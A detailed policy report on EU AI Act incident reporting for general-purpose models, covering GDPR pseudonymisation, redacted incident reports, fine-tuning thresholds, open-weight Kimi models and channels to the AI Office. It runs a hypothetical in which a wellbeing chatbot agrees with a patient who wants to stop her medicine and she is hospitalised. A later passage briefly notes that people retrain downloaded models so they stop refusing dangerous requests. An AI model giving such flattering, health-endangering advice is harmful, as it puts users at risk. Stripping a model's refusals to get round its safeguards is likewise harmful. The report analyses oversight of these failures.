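Pseudonymisation replaces names and similar details with codes and stores the key to those codes separately. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained when the recipient of such data has to treat it as personal. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed some of the comments in pseudonymised form to the advisory company Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

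According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), its press release on the case, the Court decided three points:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everybody in every case. If the recipient cannot identify the person, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the original controller could identify them when it collected the data. What the recipient can do makes no difference.

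The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the judgment also matters for companies because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), points out that the case did not involve sensitive data, which is a reason for caution with health records.

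The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, apply the judgment to private companies. In an example close to the woman's case, a hospital sends extracts from patient records, with no identifying details, to an independent research institute. The institute decides for itself how to use the extracts, so they are personal data for the institute only if it can identify the patients. But data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor. Pseudonymisation might therefore take the transcript outside the GDPR for a model provider that investigates independently, but not for one that works on the clinic's instructions.

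Even an independent investigation faces two obstacles. The first is that the woman's own words can identify her. Under the draft guidelines, a company can identify somebody without knowing their name if it can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. A model provider with the original conversation in its logs could search for one of her sentences and find the account and any user identifier that the firm had sent. After 30 days, or with zero data retention, the provider might have nothing left to match. It can therefore be easier for the firm to share its own copy after the provider has deleted its logs.

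The second obstacle is that a model provider that learns of a serious incident has to report it to the AI Office, which might be able to identify the woman with help from national authorities. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody who may be able to identify the person, the EDPB would treat the data as personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the recipient. On this reading, her transcript could be personal data for the model provider because the AI Act requires a report. A contractual promise not to identify her would help, but the EDPB does not treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

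Pseudonymisation does not release the sender from the GDPR either. The clinic or firm can still identify the woman, so it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exemption to prepare the extract. The Board presumes that those covering the original processing also cover this step if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. This presumption helps a clinic that is investigating harm to its own patient more than a firm that wants to help its supplier. After the SRB judgment, the controller should also state in its privacy notice from the start that it may send incident reports to the model provider, even if it plans to remove all names.

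These guidelines could still change. The Board's consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### How the AI Act fits with the GDPR

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force for personal data that companies handle under the Act, with exceptions for bias detection and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under an authority's supervision. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council extended the rule on bias detection to let more companies use health data and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. One of the existing safeguards bars companies from passing the data to others, so the rule would not help a firm send a transcript to its model provider.

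The rule on bias also weakens the argument that Article 55 permits the use of health data. The legislators expressly declared bias detection a substantial public interest and set conditions for it, but did neither for incident reports. But a provider can hardly report "serious harm to a person's health" without any information about health. The most plausible reading is that Article 55 allows a description of the harm and the facts needed to understand it, and that a full transcript with the patient's name needs a much stronger justification.

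Under Measure 9.2 of the Code of Practice, signatories commit to reporting the required details of an incident. They may redact details only where other EU law makes this necessary, and not merely to avoid embarrassment.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, including its AI Office, and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, particularly trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 55 expressly applies these rules to incident reports, which removes one reason for withholding a downstream firm's instructions to the model. But Article 78 was not written for ordinary dealings between the firm and the model provider, so the firm still needs a confidentiality clause in their contract.

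Confidentiality also does not prevent authorities from issuing warnings. If the AI Office published a warning about the chatbot, it would have to consider whether readers could identify a person from the details. In an earlier case about a Commission press release, the CJEU took into account the research skills of investigative journalists. Such journalists could identify a patient from a rare diagnosis and the name of a small clinic.

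Official guidance on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together is late. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that the Commission and the EDPB would publish a joint draft within months. In June, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, still expected the draft soon and a final version possibly by the end of the year (*A view from Brussels*, 2026). By early December there was no sign of a published draft. The guidance could usefully settle whether Article 55 covers health data and whether a firm may report voluntarily to its model provider.

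A second reform proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR along with other digital laws. The Commission originally proposed adding to the definition of personal data that information may be personal for one company but not for another. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so companies cannot yet rely on any of the changes.

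### A redacted report on the woman's transcript

Suppose the woman has not given consent. The firm, with the clinic's agreement, sends the model provider a redacted report and keeps the original. The report might look like this:

| Information | What the firm or clinic has | What the redacted report contains | What becomes harder to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, email address and patient number | "An adult patient" and a random case number | Whether another report describes the same person |
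| Timing | Exact times of the messages and the hospital admission | "March 2029; admitted within a week" | Whether she stopped the medicine before or after the chatbot's answer |
| Health | Diagnosis, medicine and dose | "A long-term prescription medicine" | Whether the advice was wrong for this medicine |
| Her last messages | Exact words | A two-sentence summary | Whether the same words produce the same answer again |
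| Earlier conversations | A month of chats | "Earlier conversations discussed side effects" | Whether the chatbot persuaded her gradually or she had already decided |
| The model's answer | Exact words | Exact words, without personal details | Whether the model was reacting to a detail that the firm removed |
| The firm's instructions to the model | Full text | A summary, to protect trade secrets | Whether the instructions or the model caused the bad advice |
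| Model version and settings | Full record | Full record | Nothing |

This report is enough to warn the model provider, which learns which version of its model encouraged a patient to stop a prescription, what the model wrote and that she went to hospital. The provider can search for similar failures and decide whether it has to report the incident. But it could not reliably reproduce the answer, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that, to find a cause, investigators need to know how the user interacted with the system. They also cite research on attacks that identify people in pseudonymised data, so even this report needs some protection.

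The firm can answer some of the remaining questions without handing over the transcript. If the old model version is still available, the firm can rerun the original conversation on it, changing one detail at a time, and report the results. The model provider would process the text during these tests, but only on the firm's instructions. The clinic would have to approve the tests, and the firm's account would need suitable retention settings.

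The firm could also invent a conversation with the same kind of question but a different life story. The EDPB recommends that companies consider using synthetic data instead of personal data when they collect material to train AI, and the same idea works for testing. If the invented conversation produces the same dangerous advice, the firm can send it to the model provider in full, and neither company needs the woman's messages to correct the fault. If it does not, a detail the firm changed may have mattered, which gives the firm a specific reason to ask her permission to share more.

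## Fine-tuned versions and openly released models

A model provider can investigate a bad answer more easily if the product uses the model as released. Some firms change the model first. They can fine-tune it on the provider's service, and the provider then runs the changed version. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, firms can also change it and run it on their own computers, in which case the provider receives no usage data.

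### Fine-tuning on the provider's own service

To fine-tune a model this way, a business normally uploads example conversations, and the model provider trains a private version on them. The business never receives the weights. Its requests still go to the provider's servers, so the provider can see as much as it sees of any other API customer, subject to the same retention agreements. The provider also has the training examples, at least for a time, and these may explain a fault. If the wellbeing firm had used conversations in which a counsellor always agrees with the client, for example, they might explain the chatbot's bad advice.

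A business that fine-tunes a model through an API may not legally count as the modifier. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission considers that control of the weights may be an important factor. The model provider keeps the weights, so the Commission could conclude that the provider made the change itself. Anything the provider does to a model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's reporting duty would then cover the fine-tuned version too.

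### The one-third test

A business that downloads a model's weights and trains them further is clearly the modifier. In the Commission's view, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

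A common rule of thumb for the computation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of floating-point operations, *N* the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a short piece of text), and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A modifier that retrains the whole model leaves *N* unchanged. The test then comes down to whether it used more than a third as many tokens as the original provider.

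Take a hypothetical systemic-risk model with 200 billion parameters that its provider trained on 25 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^25 operations:

| Training data for the modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sample chats | 20 million | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.00008% | No |
| A large medical library | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.4% | No |
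| A very large collection of web text | 5 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | Only if it cannot find out or estimate the original's computation |
| Twice as much web text | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

The table includes an exception because a model provider may not disclose how much computation it used. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the European Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold for systemic-risk models (about 3.3 × 10^24 operations). For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10^23 operations.

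If a modification falls below the compute threshold, only the original provider has a duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. The modifier may still have duties as the provider of an AI system. As the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, a company whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider. This does not depend on how much compute the modification used, so a firm that fine-tuned a model on 20,000 chats might have to report an incident to a national authority but not to the AI Office.

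Above the threshold, a modified version of a systemic-risk model also counts as a systemic-risk model. The modifier must notify the Commission and report serious incidents itself, because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. But the original provider may also have to report the same incident, because the Code of Practice covers incidents to which a signatory's model led "directly or indirectly", and the fault might come from the original training.

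The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third threshold at present, and the threshold misses some changes that matter for safety. Some people retrain downloaded models so that they no longer refuse dangerous requests, which can take very little computation. Merging the weights of two existing models may take no further training. The Commission could still argue that such a change makes the modifier a provider, since the one-third figure is only indicative. However, it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An anonymous hobbyist who publishes a model without safeguards is also unlikely to set up a process for tracking incidents, even if the law requires one.

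### Why open release does not end the duty

The AI Act's exemptions for openly licensed models do not apply to systemic-risk models. The legislators reasoned that a model is already transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. That would not justify an exemption from incident reporting, because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has contributed to a death. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement, but a firm may download a model without ever dealing with anyone who could sign one.

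The duty to track serious incidents continues after the provider has lost control of copies of its model. Signatories of the Code promise to track these incidents throughout the model's lifecycle, and the Commission counts the model's use as part of that lifecycle. By contrast, the commitment to protect a model against theft ends once its weights are public (Samwald et al.).

Under the guidelines, a company that uploads a model to a public platform for download in the EU places it on the EU market. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the platform. A developer outside the EU might try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding use in the EU. If a software firm then obtained the model abroad and sold a product built on it in the EU, the European Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider. Even a small company that overlooked the exclusion in the licence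 could take on the full duties of a systemic-risk provider.

### Open-weight models above or near the threshold

At least one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, is clearly above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta released it in 2024 and reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is probably above the threshold too. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The computation behind K3.1 Pro does not seem to be public, but a rough estimate is possible from two earlier models:

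- **Kimi K2.** The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. This makes about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold.
- **Kimi K3.** The model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot used the same number of tokens as for K2, the total would be about 9.7 × 10^24, only 3% below the threshold. With just over 16 trillion tokens, K3 would pass it.

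K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total parameters, the same as K3. If Moonshot developed it from K3, the additional training counts towards its total training compute too. A model can also qualify as a systemic-risk model through its capabilities. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro rivals the top US models on coding (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That claim would make it harder for the company to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

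Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were not among the signatories listed on the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in September 2026, so the Code's reporting deadlines do not bind them. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. There is no clear public sign that Moonshot has done so. It might need a representative even if K3.1 Pro is below the systemic-risk threshold, because the model's licence may not qualify as free and open-source. According to the blog Interconnected, companies can use Kimi K3 internally for free but must make a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service. The Commission does not accept a licence as free and open-source if particular uses require a separate commercial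 licence. If K3.1 Pro's licence has the same condition as Kimi K3's, Moonshot cannot use the open-source exemptions.

A missing representative would matter for supervision. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough. Without a representative, the AI Office has no obvious person in the EU to contact for either the discussions or the use of those powers.

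### How many derivatives exist and how well people record their ancestry

A product may run on a copy of a model that has been altered more than once. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its maker further trained another model's weights, merged them with others or quantised them (stored them less precisely to save memory). For example, a firm might use a quantised copy of somebody's medical version of Kimi, and each person who altered the model might have renamed it.

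There seems to be no reliable count of derivatives, for Kimi or for open models in general. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) collected 1,048,575 entries from Hugging Face, including both originals and derivatives. The platform may well have held more models, because 1,048,575 is exactly the number of rows that fit below a header in an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers used Hugging Face's own labels to sort 515,480 models by type of task, which suggests that about half had no usable label for even this basic information.

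*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) gives a better idea of how reliably people record a model's ancestry. The researchers examined 2,055 pairs of a derived model and its base model. In 94% of the pairs, the derived model was a fine-tuned version. They searched each derived model's card, the description on its page, for the names of other models. The names included the correct base model in 54.3% of cases. A statistical method that used only known links between models ranked the correct base first in 44% of cases, compared with 54% for the card search.

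The live platform's records are probably better than this, because the researchers used cards without their headers, which can contain a field for the base model. But a benchmark can include only pairs with known ancestry, so it leaves out the models with the worst records, which would cause the most trouble after an incident.

Researchers are also trying to reconstruct a model's ancestry after the fact. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent and that no intermediate version is missing. Merged models have several parents, and many companies presumably never publish the versions they fine-tune for their own products. The method would therefore be least reliable for some of the products where a provider most needs to trace its model.

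### Where news can still come from

Model-hosting platforms offer the most direct public channel. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro has a community discussion section, which Moonshot can read even if it has no usage data. But the wellbeing firm could not post the woman's transcript on a public page, and a firm that fears a lawsuit is unlikely to describe the incident there. Users of a derivative may also complain on the derivative's page, where the original provider might never look.

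Hugging Face cannot fill this gap from its own records, because it does not see what people do with a downloaded copy. Moonshot's page, for example, explains how to run K3.1 Pro on the user's own machine, with a sample request to "localhost". A platform can learn directly of attacks on its own systems, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats that intrusion as reportable under the Act.

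**Companies that host open models** know much more, because they run the model for paying customers. Like cloud resellers, they have the customers' account details and may store prompts. If Moonshot's licence requires these companies to sign an agreement with it, Moonshot could include a duty to pass on reports of serious incidents. This is probably the most promising channel for an open model, since a few agreements could cover many products. The agreements would not cover firms that run the model on their own computers.

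**Security advisories** are public notices of software flaws, usually listing the affected versions and a fix. They work well for the code that comes with a model. Moonshot's instructions, for example, include a setting that lets code from the model's page run on the user's machine, and a flaw in that code could affect everyone who follows the instructions. Advisories are less likely to cover a model's tendency to agree with people who want to stop their medicine, because that is much harder to describe as a flaw with a fix.

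**Researchers and developers on forums** can notice problems that no customer reports. Several of the monitoring methods that Samwald and colleagues suggest need no access to conversations. Providers can pay rewards for reports of flaws, support independent research, or search software repositories and known malware for signs that somebody is using their model. These methods may reveal a widely shared version of the model that lacks safeguards before anyone is hurt. They would be much less likely to uncover a single injury in an app whose users do not know which model it runs on.

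Public bodies also test open models. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese models alongside US and European ones. Open weights make testing easier because testers do not need the provider's cooperation. The AI Office could learn of a dangerous capability this way even if the provider never contacted it, but a test cannot show that somebody has already been harmed.

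### What a provider can do after release

The provider of a closed model can correct it or switch it off on its own servers. The Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risks, but this achieves much less for an open model. The provider can delete its own files from Hugging Face, which prevents new downloads from that page, but existing copies still work and other people can upload them again.

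Precautions before release therefore matter more. According to Constantin, Moonshot removed training data about hacking before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, and Moonshot says this weakened the model's hacking skills. Every downloaded copy starts with this precaution in place, but someone with suitable data could probably train some of the skills back in.

A provider can also offer a model only through its own service at first, study how people use it, and publish the weights later. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights about two weeks later. Two weeks may be long enough to notice obvious misuse, but it would have been too short to reveal the problem in the example, where the woman had used the chatbot for a month before anything went wrong.

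A provider that learns of an incident after releasing a model can still act on it. It can publish a corrected version, and companies that host the model can move their customers to that version. It can also post a warning on the model's page, with a filter or safer instructions for firms that run their own copies. If it reports the incident, it can recommend steps to the AI Office and national authorities, which may be able to reach product makers that the provider cannot identify.

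An incident should also affect decisions about later models. Signatories must update their risk assessment if a serious incident or near miss involving their model or a similar one materially undermines their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A company that learns how one open model harmed people might remove a capability from the next or not publish its weights.

Monitoring is therefore worthwhile even though nobody can recall the weights. But the AI Office cannot reasonably expect the provider of an open model to find as many incidents as a company with full logs. A provider that stops looking for incidents after publishing the weights has not made a reasonable effort, but a provider probably has if it reads discussions about its model, follows the most popular derivatives and asks hosting companies for incident reports.

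Even a diligent provider depends on other people's records. Suppose the wellbeing firm runs a derivative on its own server and learns that the woman is in hospital. If the derivative's model card names the original model, the firm can contact the original provider the same day. If not, the firm may have to ask the person who uploaded the derivative. That person could be anonymous and, below the one-third threshold, has no reporting duty under Article 55.

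## How reports, complaints and expert alerts reach the AI Office

A public authority may know about an incident even if nobody in the supply chain tells the model provider. The downstream provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to a national authority, which must inform the European Commission. But the AI Act does not clearly require the Commission to inform the model provider, so the Commission may not pass the information on.

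### From the national authority to the Commission

Under Article 73(11), national authorities must notify the Commission of any serious incident "immediately", whether or not they have acted on it. The paragraph refers them to Article 20 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance (checks on products already on sale). Authorities that follow Article 20 use Safety Gate, formerly RAPEX, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. It mostly carries warnings about goods such as toys and phone chargers.

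A notice under Article 20 must include all available details, in particular the product's identity, origin and supply chain, the risk, and any measures that the authority or a company has taken. A model is arguably part of a software product's supply chain. But the legislators presumably had factories, importers and shops in mind, and an authority could easily send a notice about the emergency-call assistant that names the software firm but not the model.

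Article 20 normally applies when an authority or a company takes measures against a product. Article 73(11) also covers incidents where nobody has taken such measures, so it probably uses only Article 20's alert system and the contents of its notice.

The notice might not reach the AI Office straight away either, because Article 73(11) mentions only the Commission. The Commission's justice and consumer department runs Safety Gate, while the AI Office belongs to the digital department. Somebody has to recognise that a report concerns a product built on a general-purpose model and forward the report. The Commission still has about a year to arrange this, since no system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027.

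In the emergency-call example, the national authority knows about the death by the end of April 2029. If it notifies the Commission immediately, the Commission knows by early May, a month before the firm writes to the model provider. But at that point the firm may still be tracing the suggestion to the model, so the notice may not name the model unless the authority asks about it and sends an update.

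### How many countries have working authorities

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify products. Another 12 had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

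The Commission keeps a list of single points of contact, the national offices through which the AI Office deals with each country. In March 2026 the list covered eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). One version, on the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. It had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although the Future of Life Institute found designations in all four.

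Since June, Germany's upper house has cleared the implementing law, which concentrates market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomed this in its press release *KI-MIG* and called on the authorities to build up their capacity quickly. In Denmark, a law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government as the coordinating authority, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The 2025 law may not cover all the rules that took effect in August 2026.

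There seems to be no complete count from late 2026. Adding Germany to the June figure gives ten countries, and Poland, where the lower house had already passed a bill, may have followed. A designated authority also needs staff who can investigate a language model. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission reminded member states that their authorities must have adequate resources. The European Parliament and Council gave the slow creation of these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

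Even in a country that is ready, a company may have to work out which authority to contact. Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies, and a Dutch bill proposes 10. A report about the emergency-call assistant could plausibly go to a health, telecommunications or general AI regulator.

### Which reports go straight to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus on AI made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the providers of two groups of AI systems. In the first group, the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. Systems in the second group are part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, whoever made the model. Under Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in either group report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

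National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system. These exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, products regulated by other EU safety laws, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

| Product | Who receives the provider's incident report | How the AI Office hears |
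|---|---|---|
| Emergency-call assistant from a separate software firm | Authority of the country where the incident happened | Through the national authority's notice to the Commission |
| Emergency-call assistant from the model provider itself | AI Office | Directly |
| Model provider's own system for controlling a power grid | Authority of the country where the incident happened | Through the national authority's notice to the Commission |
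| High-risk recruitment tool built into a very large platform | AI Office | Directly, even if another company made the model |
| Wellbeing chatbot, not high-risk | Nobody | From the model provider, if it finds out, or from an outsider |

Most of the direct reports will therefore come from companies that sell products built on their own models. If the model provider sells its own emergency-call assistant, a call centre's report reaches it directly. When a separate firm sells the product, the report has to pass through more organisations, and the AI Office depends on a national authority to forward it.

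The platform rule is a partial exception. PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists LinkedIn among the designated platforms. If a recruitment tool on LinkedIn ran on another company's model and unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the AI Office would receive the incident report directly and could link it to the model.

After receiving a direct report, the AI Office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority of the country where the system's provider or its legal representative is based, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sells an assistant that contributes to a death in Greece, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. The Greek authority should still hear from the call centre that deployed the assistant, because deployers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision.

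### Requests from national authorities

A national authority may find a problem in a system that only the AI Office can supervise. Under Article 75(2a), it can ask the AI Office to act if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach of the Act. The request must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, identify the rules involved and give the reasons for the suspicion, including any harmful effects. The authority must send it through its country's single point of contact, which is a problem for countries that do not have one.

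The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it opens a case, it must keep the single point of contact informed of major developments. Four months is reasonable for deciding whether to investigate a large company, but a dangerous answer could reach many more users in that time. Article 75a(2) also allows an authority to send a request when it merely has "reason to suspect" non-compliance, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

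Neither of the firm's products in the example falls under Article 75(2a), because the firm did not make the model. The authority investigating the man's death would more likely need Article 75(3). It applies when an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model, despite all appropriate efforts to obtain it. The authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

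For example, the authority might want to know whether the model provider's own tests had shown that the model underestimates chest pain. The firm would probably not have those results. If the AI Office already has them on file, it can answer without contacting the provider. Otherwise it has to ask the provider, which would then learn that an authority is investigating a product built on its model.

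National authorities have two other ways to involve the AI Office. Under Article 75(2), they must work with it on compliance checks when they suspect that a general-purpose AI system breaks the rules for a high-risk purpose. Such a system might be an office chatbot that a hospital could also use to rank patients. Under Article 88(2), authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers when the authorities need this for their own work. Either route could alert the AI Office to a flaw in a model, but only if someone at the national authority first suspects the model.

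### Complaints from downstream providers

A firm that builds on another company's model, known as a downstream provider, also has the right under Article 89(2) to complain about that company directly to the AI Office. The Commission published a channel for such complaints on 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm emails a completed, signed form in any official EU language. It must explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The Commission encourages supporting documents.

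The complaint has to allege that the model provider broke Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, and an accident by itself does not breach those articles. A provider could have tested its model carefully, supplied all the required documentation and searched for incidents every week, and the model could still get one ambulance call wrong. If the firm knows only that a man has died, it can report the incident but has no basis for alleging an infringement.

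A firm could also complain when nobody has been hurt, for example because the provider never supplied the model's documentation. An incident can itself lead to a complaint if the provider knows about it and handles it badly. Suppose the firm writes to the model provider on 2 June about the man's death, the provider replies that it does not deal with individual cases, and nobody contacts the firm again. The firm could complain that the provider has failed to report the incident, but it might be wrong, because incident reports are confidential and it cannot check whether the AI Office has received one.

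Firms also have reasons not to complain about a supplier they depend on. The channel is not anonymous. PPC Land reports, citing the Commission's privacy statement, that the Commission keeps the personal data in complaints for 10 years after closing the file, and that the company complained about can gain access to the file to defend itself. A firm that fears losing access to the model is unlikely to file a named complaint unless it has another supplier ready.

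The Commission will tell a firm if its complaint is ineligible, but it has not committed to a deadline for its decision. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the firm comment before closing them without a decision (Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). It is unclear whether any firm has used the channel yet.

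### What patients and employees can do

The woman who used the wellbeing chatbot cannot use this channel, because she is not a downstream provider. The AI Office has a separate complaint tool for individuals and organisations, but it covers only AI systems the AI Office supervises. The European Commission expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 from the tool, so she could not use it to complain about the model provider. If she used it to complain about the app, the AI Office could, with her consent, refer her to a national authority.

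National authorities accept complaints from anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken the AI Act. The woman would have to identify a rule that the app broke, and the Act has no general rule against bad medical advice in products that are not high-risk. Her complaint might still be useful if an official reads it, asks the firm about the model and informs the AI Office. The Act does not require the official to do so, because Article 73(11) builds on the reporting system for high-risk products.

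Employees can report anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or a provider of systems the AI Office supervises. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name. Someone on a model provider's support team could use the tool to report that managers had ignored letters about injuries. It is less clear whether the software firm's employees could use it, because the AI Office does not supervise the firm's products. They would have to argue that working for one of the model provider's customers is a professional connection.

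### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act's scientific panel has 60 members and held its first meeting shortly before August 2026. *Article 90* of the Act allows the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. An alert is meant to trigger a follow-up such as an investigation, according to *Recital 163*.

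An alert must give a contact point at the model provider, the facts, the reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Panel members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. At least a simple majority of the members must vote for it, which means 31 of 60.
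3. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. It can ask for more information, in which case the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
5. If the AI Office decides to act, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model or require the provider to take measures. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Otherwise, the AI Office closes the alert.

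A single death is unlikely to count as a risk at Union level, but a pattern of similar cases might. If fifty products in several countries ran on the same model and encouraged users to stop taking their medicines, the scientific panel could reasonably warn the AI Office, even if no case was a serious incident on its own. The panel is one of the few bodies that could act on near misses or small harms without showing that anyone broke the law.

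The panel would first need to find out about the fifty products, and the implementing regulation does not give it regular incident reports. The panel can hold a hearing with outside parties, such as hospitals or software firms, if at least three members request it. An expert whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task can also ask the AI Office to obtain information from a model provider, if a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only that expert and two colleagues may see what the provider sends.

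National authorities can also ask for the panel's help. The authority investigating the man's death might request an expert on language models, and the AI Office would have two weeks to decide. The panel could learn about incidents this way, and an expert who helped several countries might notice that their cases involved the same model.

It is also unclear whether the panel has issued any alerts. The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations but not alerts, so an alert could remain secret. Frequent alerts are unlikely because each one needs 31 votes, and experts may want stronger evidence than a handful of complaints before they support one. A smaller group can still contact the AI Office informally, but the two-week deadline does not apply in that case.

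### What the AI Office can ask model providers

The AI Office can also seek information without waiting for a report. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documentation that a model provider must keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first discuss the same questions with the provider less formally, in a "structured dialogue".

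The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. They went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include tracking and reporting serious incidents. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

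The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which applies to models, has no separate category for simple requests and states that the provider "shall supply" the information, so a provider that treated the August letter as optional would be taking a risk.

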